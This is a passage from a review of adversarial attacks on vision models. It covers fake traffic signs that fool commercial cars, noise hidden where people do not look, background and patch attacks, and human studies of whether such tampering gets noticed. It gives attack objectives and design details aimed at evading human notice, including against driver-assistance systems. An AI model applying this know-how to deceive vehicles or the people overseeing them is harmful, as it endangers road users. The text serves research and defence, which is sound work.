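With fake Chinese speed limit signs, DiffSign's success rate rose from 14.6% without a chosen style to 65.7% when it imitated a picture, and to 82.5% when the attacker started from a real sign and used words to change parts of it. The image generator needed this guidance because it had learned little about Chinese signs. The result is consistent with the argument about the strongest possible pattern, because a search seldom finds that pattern, and a good starting point can matter more than the freedom to try anything.

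An attacker can also make up for the limits a disguise imposes by making a larger change, which isn't possible with noise that people aren't supposed to see. Duan and colleagues tested AdvCam on 2,000 pictures with regions from 40 to 120 pixels on each side. Enlarging the region improved the success rate by up to 40%, while giving more weight to the adversarial loss improved it by up to 20%. A convincing stain can cover much of a sign, so the extra space may help the attack more than the disguise limits it.

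Patterns that mean something to people may also work on more models. In digital tests on eight detectors, an older attack called SIB, which adjusts individual pixels, succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was built for and at most 20.4% on any other. DiffSign's success rate ranged from 42% to 100%. Among the umbrellas, only the pattern shaped like a person deceived commercial drones. It lacked the progressive design that had brought the drone within half a metre in the earlier tests. Xie and colleagues therefore had to choose between drawing a drone with a known model very close and deceiving drones with unknown models. But looking natural isn't enough. NDD, an earlier attack that also used an image generator, had an average success rate of only 15.3% on the same eight detectors when its pictures lacked the word "STOP".

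### Commercial cars

Researchers got the early results on classifiers they had built or downloaded. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one car's system in real driving, and the researchers had designed the changes to be less noticeable to people.

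A broader test gave much less consistent results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first large-scale measurement of physical attacks on commercial traffic sign recognition systems. Some published attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but this success didn't generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than they had expected from the academic work.

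They say spatial memorisation, which is common in commercial systems, may be a major reason. A car with this feature remembers where it detected a sign, even if it no longer recognises the sign in later frames. Eykholt and colleagues had assumed that a car would take a majority vote over several frames, and this assumption makes a large difference to how well their stickers work.

Suppose a car examines ten frames, the stickers work in each frame 84.8% of the time, and the car reads the sign correctly whenever they fail. If the frames are independent and the car takes a majority vote, the stickers succeed about 99% of the time. If one correct reading is enough for the car to record a stop sign, they succeed only when all ten frames are wrong, which happens about 19% of the time. Real frames are not independent, since a bad angle or a patch of glare lasts for several of them, so these figures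 show only the direction of the effect.

Memory instead helps a fake sign, which may need to fool the car only once. DiffSign's fake stop sign worked in 47.8% of frames at night. On the same assumptions, it would usually fail to fool the car in a majority of ten frames, but the chance of fooling it at least once would be over 99%. Ma and colleagues therefore argue that their attack could succeed against the whole system every time, even at night. Wang and colleagues' results are thus stronger evidence against the effectiveness of stickers that hide a real sign than against that of pictures that imitate one.

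DiffSign did work on commercial cars. Ma and colleagues drove two cars from leading brands past their posters ten times in each arrangement, and the cars displayed the fake sign in 97% of the runs. After each run they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that one detection couldn't count twice. But they tested only two systems, one with a fake speed limit and the other with a fake "children crossing" sign. Two of the researchers had also worked on the study by Wang and colleagues.

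A run counted as successful if the sign appeared on the dashboard or central display. Emergency stops happened only in a simulator, where the car stopped for the fake stop sign in all ten runs. In a real car on a fast road, a 5 km/h limit on the dashboard could make the driver suspicious.

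## Changes placed where people do not look

A disguised sticker has to look innocent when someone examines it. An attacker can avoid that requirement by putting strong noise in the parts of a picture where people don't look. In 2020, Tong and colleagues proposed the dual-perturbation attack, which allows small changes in the foreground and much larger ones in the background. It favours background noise that is unlikely to draw people's gaze.

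### Two bounds and a salience term

The standard attack problem has one limit, ε, for the whole picture. The dual-perturbation attack has two, and looks for the perturbation δ that achieves

$$\max_{\|\delta \circ \mathcal{F}(x)\|_p \le \varepsilon_F,\;\; \|\delta \circ \mathcal{B}(x)\|_p \le \varepsilon_B} \; L(x+\delta,\, y) + \lambda \, \mathcal{S}(x+\delta)$$

The mask 𝓕(x) has ones in the foreground and zeros elsewhere, and 𝓑(x) is the reverse. The symbol ∘ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so δ ∘ 𝓕(x) is the part of the perturbation in the foreground. The score 𝓢 is the share of people's gaze that a program predicts will land on the foreground, and the weight λ sets how much 𝓢 counts relative to the classifier's loss L. If λ is zero, the attacker uses gaze only to draw the masks. Setting one of the limits to zero confines the attack to a single region. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks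 To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, a later paper from 2025, confines PGD and other standard attacks in this way by applying a mask.

In their main experiments, Tong and colleagues used ℓ2 limits of 2 for the foreground and 20 for the background. The two regions share no pixels, so the ℓ2 size of the whole change can reach the square root of 2² + 20², or about 20.1. That is about ten times the ordinary bound of 2, and the background accounts for 99% of the squared total.

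The pictures were 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. If each region covers half the picture and the noise is spread evenly within each region, a typical foreground value changes by about 2 levels on the 0–255 scale and a typical background value by about 19. Few people would see the foreground noise, but many would see the background noise if they looked for it.

### DeepGaze II and the foreground score

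To estimate where people will look, the attack uses a gaze-prediction program. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2016), in *DeepGaze II*, describe how it works:

1. Pass the picture through VGG-19, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects, and record the output of five of its layers.
2. Use a second, small network to turn the numbers at each location into one score.
3. Blur the scores and adjust them for people's habit of looking near the centre of any picture.
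4. Convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one over the whole picture.

If the program DeepGaze II gives a pixel a probability of 0.01, that pixel should receive one in every hundred fixations, which are the pauses between eye movements. Kümmerer and colleagues compared DeepGaze II with two other predictions. The crude one used only people's habit of looking near the centre, and the very good one predicted each viewer's fixations from where other people looked in the same picture. DeepGaze II's improvement over the crude prediction was 87% as large as the good one's. Its worst failures included a faint logo on a bakery window and a shop sign photographed at an angle, which people looked at even though the program had not predicted it.

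Tong and colleagues draw the mask in two ways. One finds the lowest and highest values that DeepGaze II predicts for a picture and puts every pixel above their midpoint in the foreground. The other uses a segmentation program, which identifies the object each pixel belongs to, and puts the object of interest in the foreground. The two masks can differ when, for example, a photograph labelled "bird" shows a person holding a parrot. Viewers may look at the person's face, which the segmentation method would put in the background.

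The foreground score 𝓢 adds up the predicted probabilities of all the foreground pixels. Suppose a picture has only nine pixels, and the attacker adds noise to the top left one. The predicted shares of fixations before and after might be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.02 & 0.04 & 0.02 \\ 0.03 & 0.30 & 0.26 \\ 0.02 & 0.28 & 0.03 \end{pmatrix} \quad \rightarrow \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.20 & 0.04 & 0.02 \\ 0.03 & 0.24 & 0.21 \\ 0.02 & 0.22 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}$$

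In the original image, the halfway point between 0.02 and 0.30 is 0.16, so three pixels form the foreground, and their score is 0.30 + 0.26 + 0.28 = 0.84. After the change, the same three pixels score 0.67 because a fifth of the fixations now land on the noise in the corner.

Suppose this noise raises the classifier's loss to 3.0, while a gentler version raises it only to 2.9 but keeps the foreground score at 0.80. With λ at 0, the attacker prefers the stronger noise. With λ at 1, the total is 3.67 for the stronger noise and 3.70 for the gentler one, so the attacker prefers the gentler one. The score can't exceed 1, so once it reaches 0.9, making the background duller can add at most 0.1 to the total when λ is 1.

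### Split, update and merge

PGD pulls a perturbation back whenever it exceeds its limit, which is hard to compute when two limits apply at once. Tong and colleagues therefore handle the regions separately:

1. Start from a random perturbation that respects both limits.
2. Split it into a foreground part and a background part with the masks.
3. Update each part. Compute the gradient of the loss plus the salience term, move each part one step in the direction that raises the total, and pull back any part that exceeds its own limit.
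4. Merge the parts by adding them together, so that the next gradient takes account of the whole altered picture.
5. Repeat from the second step.

Take the four-pixel image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8) again, with the middle two pixels as the foreground, a foreground limit of 0.1 and a background limit of 1. Suppose one step produces a foreground part of (+0.09, −0.12) and a background part of (+0.3, −0.4). The foreground part has an ℓ2 norm of 0.15, so the projection shrinks it by a third to (+0.06, −0.08). The background part has a norm of 0.5, which is within its limit, so it stays as it is. Merging the two parts gives a perturbation of (+0.3, +0.06, −0.08, −0.4) and an altered image of (0.5, 0.56, 0.42, 0.4).

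### The 2020 results

The main tests used ImageNet-10, a set of photographs in ten classes such as bear, bus and bicycle. Foreground scores after the attack were mostly above 0.9, although the foreground usually covers only 50–60% of a picture. Raising λ increased the scores further, especially against an adversarially trained classifier, and a moderate increase in λ made the attack only slightly less effective.

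A classifier adversarially trained with ordinary PGD at a bound of 2 labelled fewer than 10% of the attacked pictures correctly when the attack's limits were 2 and 20. This is not surprising, because the attack's total size was ten times what the training had covered. Attacks built on one model and tried on another lowered accuracy by up to 40 points more than PGD did, but this comparison has the same mismatch, because the PGD perturbations were again limited to 2.

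Tong and colleagues also attacked randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and combines the classifier's predictions. On a set of very small pictures, one version of this defence classified 71.4% correctly without an attack. Accuracy fell to 9.6% when the attacker could change foreground values by up to 4 levels and background values by up to 20, and to 0.4% when both limits doubled.

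The paper's defence replaces PGD with the dual-perturbation attack in adversarial training. On ImageNet-10, the classifier trained this way was up to 40 points more accurate under the new attack than the one trained with ordinary PGD. It was also about 20 points more accurate against ordinary PGD when the bound was above 3, and it lost little accuracy on clean pictures. The test set had only 100 pictures, so small differences mean little, but a 40-point gap is too large to put down to chance.

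These results don't show how much of the benefit came from treating the regions differently. The new classifier was trained against much larger changes than the one it was compared with. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained against PGD with a bound of about 20 over the whole picture. Such large changes might alter the foreground too much for the label to remain correct, which would be a good reason to set a separate limit for each region. Tong and colleagues set λ to 0 during training, so the salience term played no part in it.

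Another defence is to remove the background. In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), classifiers trained on objects cut out of their surroundings withstood attacks better than those trained on full pictures. But this defence requires cutting the object out of every new picture, and an attacker may be able to fool the program that does it. Tong and colleagues avoid this weakness by using masks only during training.

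*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) does the same for a different purpose. It pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds during training, so that a classifier can't learn to recognise an object by its usual surroundings. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023), a later defence that also uses a gaze predictor, chooses fixation points with DeepGaze III, assuming that the places where people look contain enough information to identify the object.

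### Whether background noise escapes suspicion

Tong and colleagues assume that visible changes arouse much more suspicion in the foreground than in the background. They did not test this assumption with people, and all their evidence about salience came from DeepGaze II.

The other argument for separating the regions is stronger, and it holds even if everybody sees the noise. The paper shows a photograph of bears with noise of up to 40 levels added either around the bears or on them. The animals are still plainly bears when the noise is around them, but it is less clear what the picture shows when the noise is on them. Background noise can therefore be much stronger before it changes the correct label, and preventing that change was the first purpose of the norm bound.

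The assumption that changes in the background arouse less suspicion than changes in the foreground doesn't always hold. Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign are in the foreground but look innocent. Strong noise in a clear sky is in the background, but anyone who looks at it will find few innocent explanations.

Even with a foreground score of 0.9, one fixation in ten should land in the background. People make about four fixations a second, so if each were independent, the chance of at least one landing there would be 34% after one second and 88% after five. That may be good enough for an attacker if the picture appears briefly in a busy feed, but not if a moderator will examine it.

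Kümmerer and colleagues trained and tested DeepGaze II mostly on data from people who were free to look wherever they liked, but a person with a task looks at whatever the task requires. People checking a document or a product label look for text, which DeepGaze II has trouble with. If it treats faint text as background, the attacker may add strong noise to the words that someone is about to read.

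The scores may also be too favourable. Where Tong and colleagues used DeepGaze II to choose the foreground, the untouched picture was almost certain to score high, because the same program chose the foreground and produced the score. The attack then uses the program's gradient to keep the score high, and earlier work had shown that this can go wrong.

Gatys, Kümmerer and colleagues (2017), in *Guiding human gaze with convolutional neural networks*, wanted to edit pictures so that people would look more, or less, at a chosen object. They used a DeepGaze model that reads the same five layers as DeepGaze II. When they adjusted the pixels directly, they created adversarial examples for this model. They could make it predict almost any pattern of gaze with changes to the pictures that people could not see.

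They avoided this problem by training a network to edit many different pictures, which left less room for tricks specific to one picture. The edits did move people's gaze. On average, the chance of looking at the chosen object rose by 43% when they wanted to increase it and fell by 22% when they wanted to reduce it. In *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models*, Borji, Che and colleagues (2019) also fooled gaze predictors with changes they describe as too subtle for people to notice.

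The dual-perturbation attack adjusts pixels directly, as Gatys and colleagues first did. When a higher λ raises the foreground score, the noise may be less eye-catching, or it may be better at fooling DeepGaze II. An eye tracker could show which, as could a gaze predictor that wasn't used in the attack.

The closest test with people supports part of the assumption. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tracked the eyes of 126 participants as they looked at computer-generated street scenes. Most scenes contained a car with an adversarial pattern on its bodywork. Participants saw each scene for 2.5 seconds and rated how natural it looked on a five-point scale. Patterns got lower naturalness ratings when people looked more at the car.

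This is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction, since a strange-looking car attracts attention. The patterns were also always on the car, so the study didn't compare them with patterns behind it. And people who rate a car as unnatural may not suspect an attack, because they may just think it is badly painted.

### Whether classifiers rely on the background

Noise in the background helps an attacker only if the classifier responds to it, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) reports that attacks changing one, three or five pixels were much less effective in the background than on the object.

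The dual-perturbation attack can still succeed because it makes large changes to tens of thousands of background values. For example, if a background pixel has a fifth of a foreground pixel's influence on the output, but the attacker can change it ten times as much, it contributes twice as much to the error.

Some attacks shift their changes towards the background even without a mask. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares an attack that keeps the ℓ2 distance small with one that does the same for LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. The LPIPS attack put a larger share of its changes in the background. This suggests that LPIPS penalises background changes less, though it doesn't show that people notice them less.

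Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Anything*, left the objects entirely alone. Their targets were object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object they find, and the aim was to make the boxes disappear. They used

$$x^* = x \circ M_{\text{objs}} + P \circ M_{\text{bg}}$$

where M_objs keeps the objects from the original picture x and M_bg fills everything else with a pattern P. Each value in P can be anything a screen can show, though a penalty on abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels keeps the pattern smooth enough for a camera to capture. They trained P on many pictures, so the same pattern could hide different objects, and they also tested it physically by displaying it on an LED screen behind real objects.

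Lian and colleagues conclude that backgrounds matter far more to these models than researchers had recognised. But their pattern replaces the whole background at full strength, so the attack shows what an extreme background can do and is weak evidence of how much a detector relies on an ordinary one. They also did not try to keep people from looking at the pattern. A glowing pattern behind a row of objects would attract attention in most places, although someone who only checks that the objects are recognisable would find nothing wrong.

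Other parts of a background can give a model useful clues, as lawns do in photographs of dogs. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* compares hand-marked and automatically generated maps of the important regions in photographs of birds. People marked only the bird. The automatically generated maps also included things like a hummingbird feeder, which is good evidence that the bird is a hummingbird but isn't part of the bird.

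### Attention maps

Researchers often use Grad-CAM to show which parts of a picture support a classifier's answer. They call the result an "attention map", although it records nothing about gaze. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built it from the feature maps in one of the network's last layers. Each feature map is a coarse grid that shows how strongly one feature, perhaps fur or a wheel, appears at each place. For a class c with score y^c, they compute

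$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

where A^k is the grid for feature k and Z is the number of cells in it. The weight α is the average effect on the class score of slightly strengthening that feature. The method adds up the weighted grids, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class.

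Suppose that a network has two features on a grid of four cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \alpha_1 = 0.5, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \alpha_2 = -0.2$$

The weighted sum is 2 in the top left, 0.3 in the top right, 0 in the bottom left and −0.6 in the bottom right. ReLU turns the −0.6 into 0, and the map highlights the top left cell. In one common network the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps closely resembled those made by covering parts of the picture in turn and recording how the score changed, which takes far more computation.

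*DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes how to train a network so that such maps highlight the edges of the picture, whatever the network's answer depends on. The maps are therefore weak evidence about a model from a supplier who has something to hide.

### A patch that the gradients overlook

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, put a square of visible noise in the corner of a photograph, away from the main object. The square was 42 pixels wide in a picture 299 pixels wide, so it covered about 2% of the area. They first computed noise for one picture and one position, but it stopped working if moved by a single pixel. They then trained patches on 100 pictures, choosing a picture and a position at random at each step, much as Brown and colleagues had done for their toaster patch.

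The researchers made patches for 14 target classes and tried each on 100 new photographs. With ordinary pixel values, the network's top answer was the attacker's label 74.1% of the time. Some targets were much easier than others. A "baseball" patch usually worked, while a "volcano" patch usually didn't, perhaps because a small square can hold a baseball's texture but not a volcano's overall shape. These are 2018 results for one network, Inception v3, whose workings the researchers knew.

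Brown and colleagues had suggested that such patches work because they are much more salient to the network than real objects are. Karmon and colleagues tested this by finding which pixels they would need to change to undo the error. They took gradient steps over the whole picture, either towards the right label or away from the wrong one, and recorded where the changes were largest. In one case, a patch made the network classify a sports car as an iPod with 98% confidence. The corrections strengthened the front of the car and its surroundings but barely changed the patch.

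To measure this across all the pictures, they found the 42-pixel square with the most correction in each picture and checked whether it overlapped the patch. When they ranked squares by their single largest correction, the top square overlapped the patch in at most 0.7% of cases. A square placed at random would overlap a corner patch about 2.7% of the time, so the largest corrections fell on the patch less often than chance would predict. When they ranked squares by total correction, the overlap was above 5% for patches with ordinary pixel values, about twice the chance rate. That is still rare, but it doesn't support the idea that the gradients ignore these patches altogether.

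Adding the patch changes the label, so the network's output depends on it. The gradient only shows which small changes would do most to restore the original label. A patch may push the network so far towards the wrong class that slightly weakening the patch makes little difference, while slightly strengthening the real object helps more. Replacing a region and following the gradient can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about how much a model relies on that region. Dutta and Zhang later found that their patch did not draw Grad-CAM's highlighted area towards it either, which would make the patch harder to find for a defender using these maps.

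Karmon and colleagues wanted a patch that wouldn't confuse a person about what the picture shows, but they did not claim that people would overlook it. Feature integration theory suggests that a square of bright noise in a plain corner would draw attention, because it differs sharply from its surroundings.

### An attack on both kinds of attention

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, set out to draw both the model's attention and people's attention away from the evidence. Their attack, DAS, computes a pattern to paint on a car. It adjusts the pattern to minimise

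$$\mathcal{L}_d + \lambda \mathcal{L}_e + \mathcal{L}_s$$

where 𝓛d concerns the model's attention, 𝓛e concerns people's, and 𝓛s keeps neighbouring pixels similar.

To calculate 𝓛d, Wang and colleagues make an attention map much like Grad-CAM's and find its connected highlighted regions. For each region, they divide the total attention in it by the number of cells outside it, and they average the results. Suppose a map of 100 cells has one region of 20 cells with a total attention of 16. The loss is 16/80, or 0.2. If the pattern breaks this region into two, each with 5 cells and a total attention of 2, the loss falls to 2/95, or about 0.02. Different networks produce similar attention maps for the same picture, so the researchers hoped that a pattern designed to disrupt one network's map would also fool other networks.

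Unlike the salience term of Tong and colleagues, the human part does not predict where people will look. The attacker starts with a design that would look normal on a car, in this case a smiling face, and 𝓛e penalises departures from it. It weights changes along the outlines of the face 81 times as much as changes elsewhere, because people rely heavily on shape to recognise things. DAS is therefore closer to the graffiti-like stickers than to noise in the background, since it gives people something innocent to see.

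In 2021 tests with simulated cars, DAS cut the accuracy of a network called ResNet-152 from 73.5% to 32.5%. The smiling face alone accounts for 26 of those 41 points. When Wang and colleagues left out 𝓛d, the part of the method that attacks the model's attention, the pattern was almost identical to the plain face, and accuracy still fell to 47.9%. On two other networks, the face increased accuracy.

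The two aims also conflict. With 𝓛d but not 𝓛e, accuracy on ResNet-152 fell slightly further, to 31.2%, but the pattern looked less like the original design. Giving 𝓛e more weight kept the face almost intact but weakened the attack.

Wang and colleagues asked 106 people to judge the results. About 60% considered the DAS pattern natural-looking, compared with about 40% to 43% for three earlier attacks. But only 49.6% chose the painted object's correct class from a list of similar classes. That share was higher than for the other attacks, but an attack should leave people in no doubt about what the object is.

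The eye-tracking study by Li and colleagues included DAS, and three of its researchers had also worked on the attack. Li and colleagues found no sign that people looked at DAS cars differently from cars with other adversarial patterns. MeshAdv, which DAS had beaten in the 2021 test, got the best naturalness ratings of the attacks, but it still averaged only 2.77 out of 5, compared with 3.93 for unpainted cars. Viewing angle and distance affected the ratings of some attacks more than others, so a ranking can depend on which views people see. When the researchers replaced the smiling face in the DAS pattern with a cat, its naturalness rating rose by 5%.

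## What people notice and suspect when they are tested

Researchers often test how well an attack is disguised by showing people pictures and asking about them. Some ask participants to find the tampering. Others ask whether a picture looks natural, could turn up in everyday life, or contains anything suspicious. These questions measure different things, so the same attack can do well on one and badly on another.

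### Searching for a patch

In *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*, Luo, Bai and Zhao (2020) designed a patch that blends in with the picture around it and asked people to find it. In *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021) describe the test in more detail. Half of the 100 pictures had the new patch, which covered less than 2% of the picture. The rest had no patch, the garish patch by Brown and colleagues, or one made with an earlier method called PS-GAN. Each participant chose a set of 20 pictures and marked every one in which they noticed a synthetic patch.

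The researchers collected 102 answer sheets. Participants marked 93.63% of the pictures with the Brown patch, 89.90% of those with the PS-GAN patch and 36.96% of those with the new patch. They also marked 12.15% of the pictures that had no patch, so some of the marks on patched pictures must have been false alarms too.

A simple correction shows how much this matters. Suppose that participants see the new patch in a fraction s of cases, and that when they don't see it, they mark the picture as often as they would mark an untouched one. Then

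$$s + (1 - s) \times 0.1215 = 0.3696$$

which gives s ≈ 0.28. The same calculation gives 0.93 for the Brown patch. So people who were looking for the new patch probably missed it about seven times in ten.

Content moderators would probably miss the patches more often than the participants did. The participants flagged one untouched picture in eight, which would be hard to sustain on a busy website, and a moderator who flagged fewer pictures would catch fewer patches.

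The test is much weaker evidence about suspicion, because a participant who followed the instructions would mark even a patch that looked harmless, such as the tie-dye peace sign.

### Judging whether a picture looks natural

In a second test, Bai and colleagues asked people to compare four kinds of picture and grade them from 4 for the most natural-looking to 1 for the least. Across 103 answer sheets, untouched pictures averaged 3.55, those with the new patch 3.08, those with the PS-GAN patch 1.91 and those with the Brown patch 1.55.

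These grades are relative, so the new patch would average about 3 even if everyone thought it looked fake, as long as people always preferred it to the two garish patches and always preferred the untouched picture to it. The average of 3.55 for untouched pictures is more informative, because it shows that participants sometimes preferred a patched picture to an untouched one.

Duan and colleagues recruited 130 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to judge each picture separately as "natural and realistic" or not. Participants made 1,953 choices, about 15 each. They accepted 80.7% of the pictures made with AdvCam, which disguises an attack as stains or other natural textures. They accepted 77.3% of those with PGD noise at a limit of 16 and 19.0% of those with an adversarial patch.

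Duan and colleagues conclude that AdvCam is as stealthy as small noise. This is a fair reading, because the gap of 3.4 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.2 points and could easily be due to chance. But the test included no unaltered pictures, so it can't show how often AdvCam made a picture look wrong. It did so for about one picture in seven if people would accept 95% of ordinary photographs, but for almost none if they would accept only 82%.

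This test also used an easy disguise. For each photograph, Duan and colleagues copied the style of another photograph of the same kind of object, so a backpack took on the texture of a different backpack. The 80.7% therefore doesn't measure how people would react to the street sign that Duan and colleagues disguised with printed stains.

The wording of the question probably mattered too. When Dutta and Zhang asked which pictures looked adversarial, participants almost always picked out a PGD patch with the same limit of 16. They could compare each altered picture with a clean one, which explains some of the difference. But someone can also notice speckles in a photograph of a mailbox and still consider it natural and realistic.

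### Judging whether a sight is ordinary

To test whether people would find their fake traffic signs inconspicuous, Ma and colleagues asked 121 people, "Do you think this image is likely to appear in daily life?" They also asked whether each picture contained a real sign of the kind the attack imitated. They didn't ask whether a picture looked adversarial or malicious, because that could have biased the answers. They compared DiffSign with three earlier attacks, NDD, SIB and FTE. Like SIB, FTE adjusts individual pixels.

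| Picture | Contains a real sign | Likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine sign | 90% | Not reported |
| NDD with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| NDD without the word | 26% | 18% |
| SIB | 21% | 12% |
| FTE | Not reported | 14% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

DiffSign's 41% is about three times the figures for SIB and FTE, but most participants still did not think its pictures were likely to appear in daily life. Ma and colleagues don't report how people answered this question for a real stop sign, an advert or genuine graffiti, so it's unclear how far 41% falls short of the figure for a harmless picture.

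A low score doesn't necessarily mean suspicion either. Some of the DiffSign pictures include pandas, and a person may consider a panda on a red octagon unlikely but harmless, like most street art. The question roughly measures how common such a sight is among harmless ones, which is only one factor in how suspicious an observer should be.

The NDD pictures with the word "STOP" seemed the most ordinary to participants, probably because most took them for real stop signs. That makes them poor examples of this attack, which is supposed to make a car detect a sign where people don't see one. In a separate test of DiffSign pictures, 100 people recognised a stop sign in 19% of pictures without the word, 28% of those without the usual colour and 35% of those without the usual shape.

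About a fifth of participants took DiffSign's pictures for real signs. A passenger who made the same mistake would not be surprised if the car stopped, but one who saw only a panda might become suspicious.

### Choosing the most suspicious umbrella

Xie and colleagues asked 200 people in the United States about suspicion directly, in a survey run through Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. They wanted to know whether their umbrella, which draws a camera drone towards the person holding it, would worry people nearby.

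The survey began with a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a day without rain. The first question was, "In the video above, do you notice a person holding an umbrella?" It also asked how participants felt about this behaviour. Of the participants, 116 had not noticed anyone with an umbrella, 65 had noticed but paid little attention, and 19 had paid special attention, most often because nobody else had an umbrella.

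These figures are about seeing a person with an umbrella. Xie and colleagues don't say that the umbrella in the video had the adversarial pattern, so the 116 are not evidence that people overlook the pattern, nor are the 65 and the 19 evidence that people noticed it and dismissed it. The next question was whether using an umbrella on a dry day is abnormal, and 158 participants thought it was acceptable.

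Participants judged the pattern only afterwards, when they saw the adversarial umbrella among eight umbrellas from ordinary shops. About 13% chose it as the most eye-catching, which put it in joint third place. Ten people chose it as the most suspicious, somewhat fewer than the average of about 16 per umbrella. That average excludes the 26.7% of participants who found none of the umbrellas suspicious, a figure from the main text of the paper. The appendix gives slightly different percentages.

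Xie and colleagues go further and conclude that the remaining 95% did not find it suspicious. This doesn't follow, because participants picked only the most suspicious umbrella. If every participant distrusted umbrellas A and B, but distrusted A slightly more, B would receive no votes. A separate rating for each umbrella would have avoided this problem.

Ten of the 200 participants chose the adversarial umbrella as suspicious. The follow-up question asked people about the umbrella they had chosen, so only these ten were asked about the adversarial one. Three of them thought it could serve an illegal purpose, but most of the ten just considered the pattern unusual.

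The survey also didn't show what the attack looks like in use. The attacker has to point the umbrella at the drone, and Xie and colleagues found that crouching behind the umbrella made the attack more likely to work. Someone crouching behind an umbrella on a dry day and aiming it at a drone would attract more attention than someone carrying one through a crowd.

The drone's operator, who may be watching the camera feed, is the person most likely to object. In a recording of one operator's screen, the tracking box jumps to a small part of the umbrella while the drone descends. An operator who noticed this might take over, whatever the public thinks of the pattern.

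### What participants already know

*How stealthy is stealthy?* tested whether knowing about adversarial examples changes how people rate pictures. The researchers first asked their 127 participants whether they knew what an adversarial example is, then had them score the alteration in each picture from 0 ("not altered") to 3 ("very much visible").

The less informed participants gave higher scores to every kind of picture, including the unaltered ones, and the researchers describe them as more "paranoid". They were more ready to report alterations, but both groups ranked the attacks in the same order, and there is no sign that the less informed group was better at telling altered pictures from clean ones.

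The paper gives no averages for the two groups, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose informed participants give clean pictures an average of 0.5 and attacked ones 1.5, while the others give 0.9 and 1.9. The others report more tampering in both kinds of picture, but the gap between clean and attacked pictures is the same for both groups. A study that showed only attacked pictures would wrongly suggest that the others were better at spotting attacks.

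The opening question may have contributed to this result. People who had never heard of adversarial examples learned from it that they existed, then had to look for alterations without knowing what these looked like. They may have blamed ordinary blur or compression. But the two groups also differed in background, since people from science or engineering were much more likely to know the term. Most participants were students or other young people, so the result may not hold for drivers or guards in general.

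If this holds more widely, it affects how to interpret tests on experts, such as the people with a machine learning background who rarely flagged Dutta and Zhang's patch. Other people might have flagged the patch more often, but they might also have flagged more clean pictures.

For SimBA-DCT, the least visible of the four attacks, 82.34% of the visibility scores were 0 or 1. For ECLIPSE, the researchers' own attack, 62.55% were. A score of 1 means "slightly visible", so both percentages include people who saw the change and would be lower if only scores of 0 counted.

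### Asking drivers whether they would take over

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a patch that looks like dirt on the road and attacks systems that keep a car in its lane. The researchers showed people frames from a drive at various moments before the attack would succeed and asked whether they would take over, a decision that matters more for safety than an opinion about a picture. Most did not treat the dirty patch as something the system couldn't handle. At two of the three levels of disguise, it seemed as innocent as a clean road patch.

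Before showing the attack, the researchers asked the same questions about the original frames and accepted only people who would not take over. This unusual baseline had no false alarms because it excluded anyone who raised one. The researchers selected people this way because the attack targets drivers who like using the system. The result therefore applies to people who already trust the system, and a more cautious driver might have intervened.

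People were much less trusting in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023). The researchers put 30 people with driving experience in the driver's seat of a parked car with driver-assistance software. 80% would have taken over driving when shown a picture of a physical patch from earlier work. The two studies used different patches and participants, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither figure is a safe estimate for drivers and patches in general.

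*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) tested an attack in which sunlight passes through two slots in a panel and casts bright stripes on the road that resemble lane markings. Participants watched videos of simulated drives with and without the stripes, in matching weather. They raised no alert about as often during drives with the stripes as during drives without them.

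Comparing the two rates is right because an alert means little if people raise it just as often when nothing is wrong. The researchers left traffic and pedestrians out of the videos to keep attention on the road. Participants therefore had a better chance of seeing the stripes than they would on a busy street, yet they apparently still struggled to tell the stripes from ordinary light. But they were watching a video and had no car to control.

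Even drivers who notice tampering may not intervene, because they may expect the car to cope with it. In *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, Garcia, Mishler and colleagues found that participants were more confident than expected that an AI system would still identify a maliciously altered stop sign. The mistake is understandable, since a sticker that barely affects how a person reads "stop" doesn't look like it would confuse a machine.

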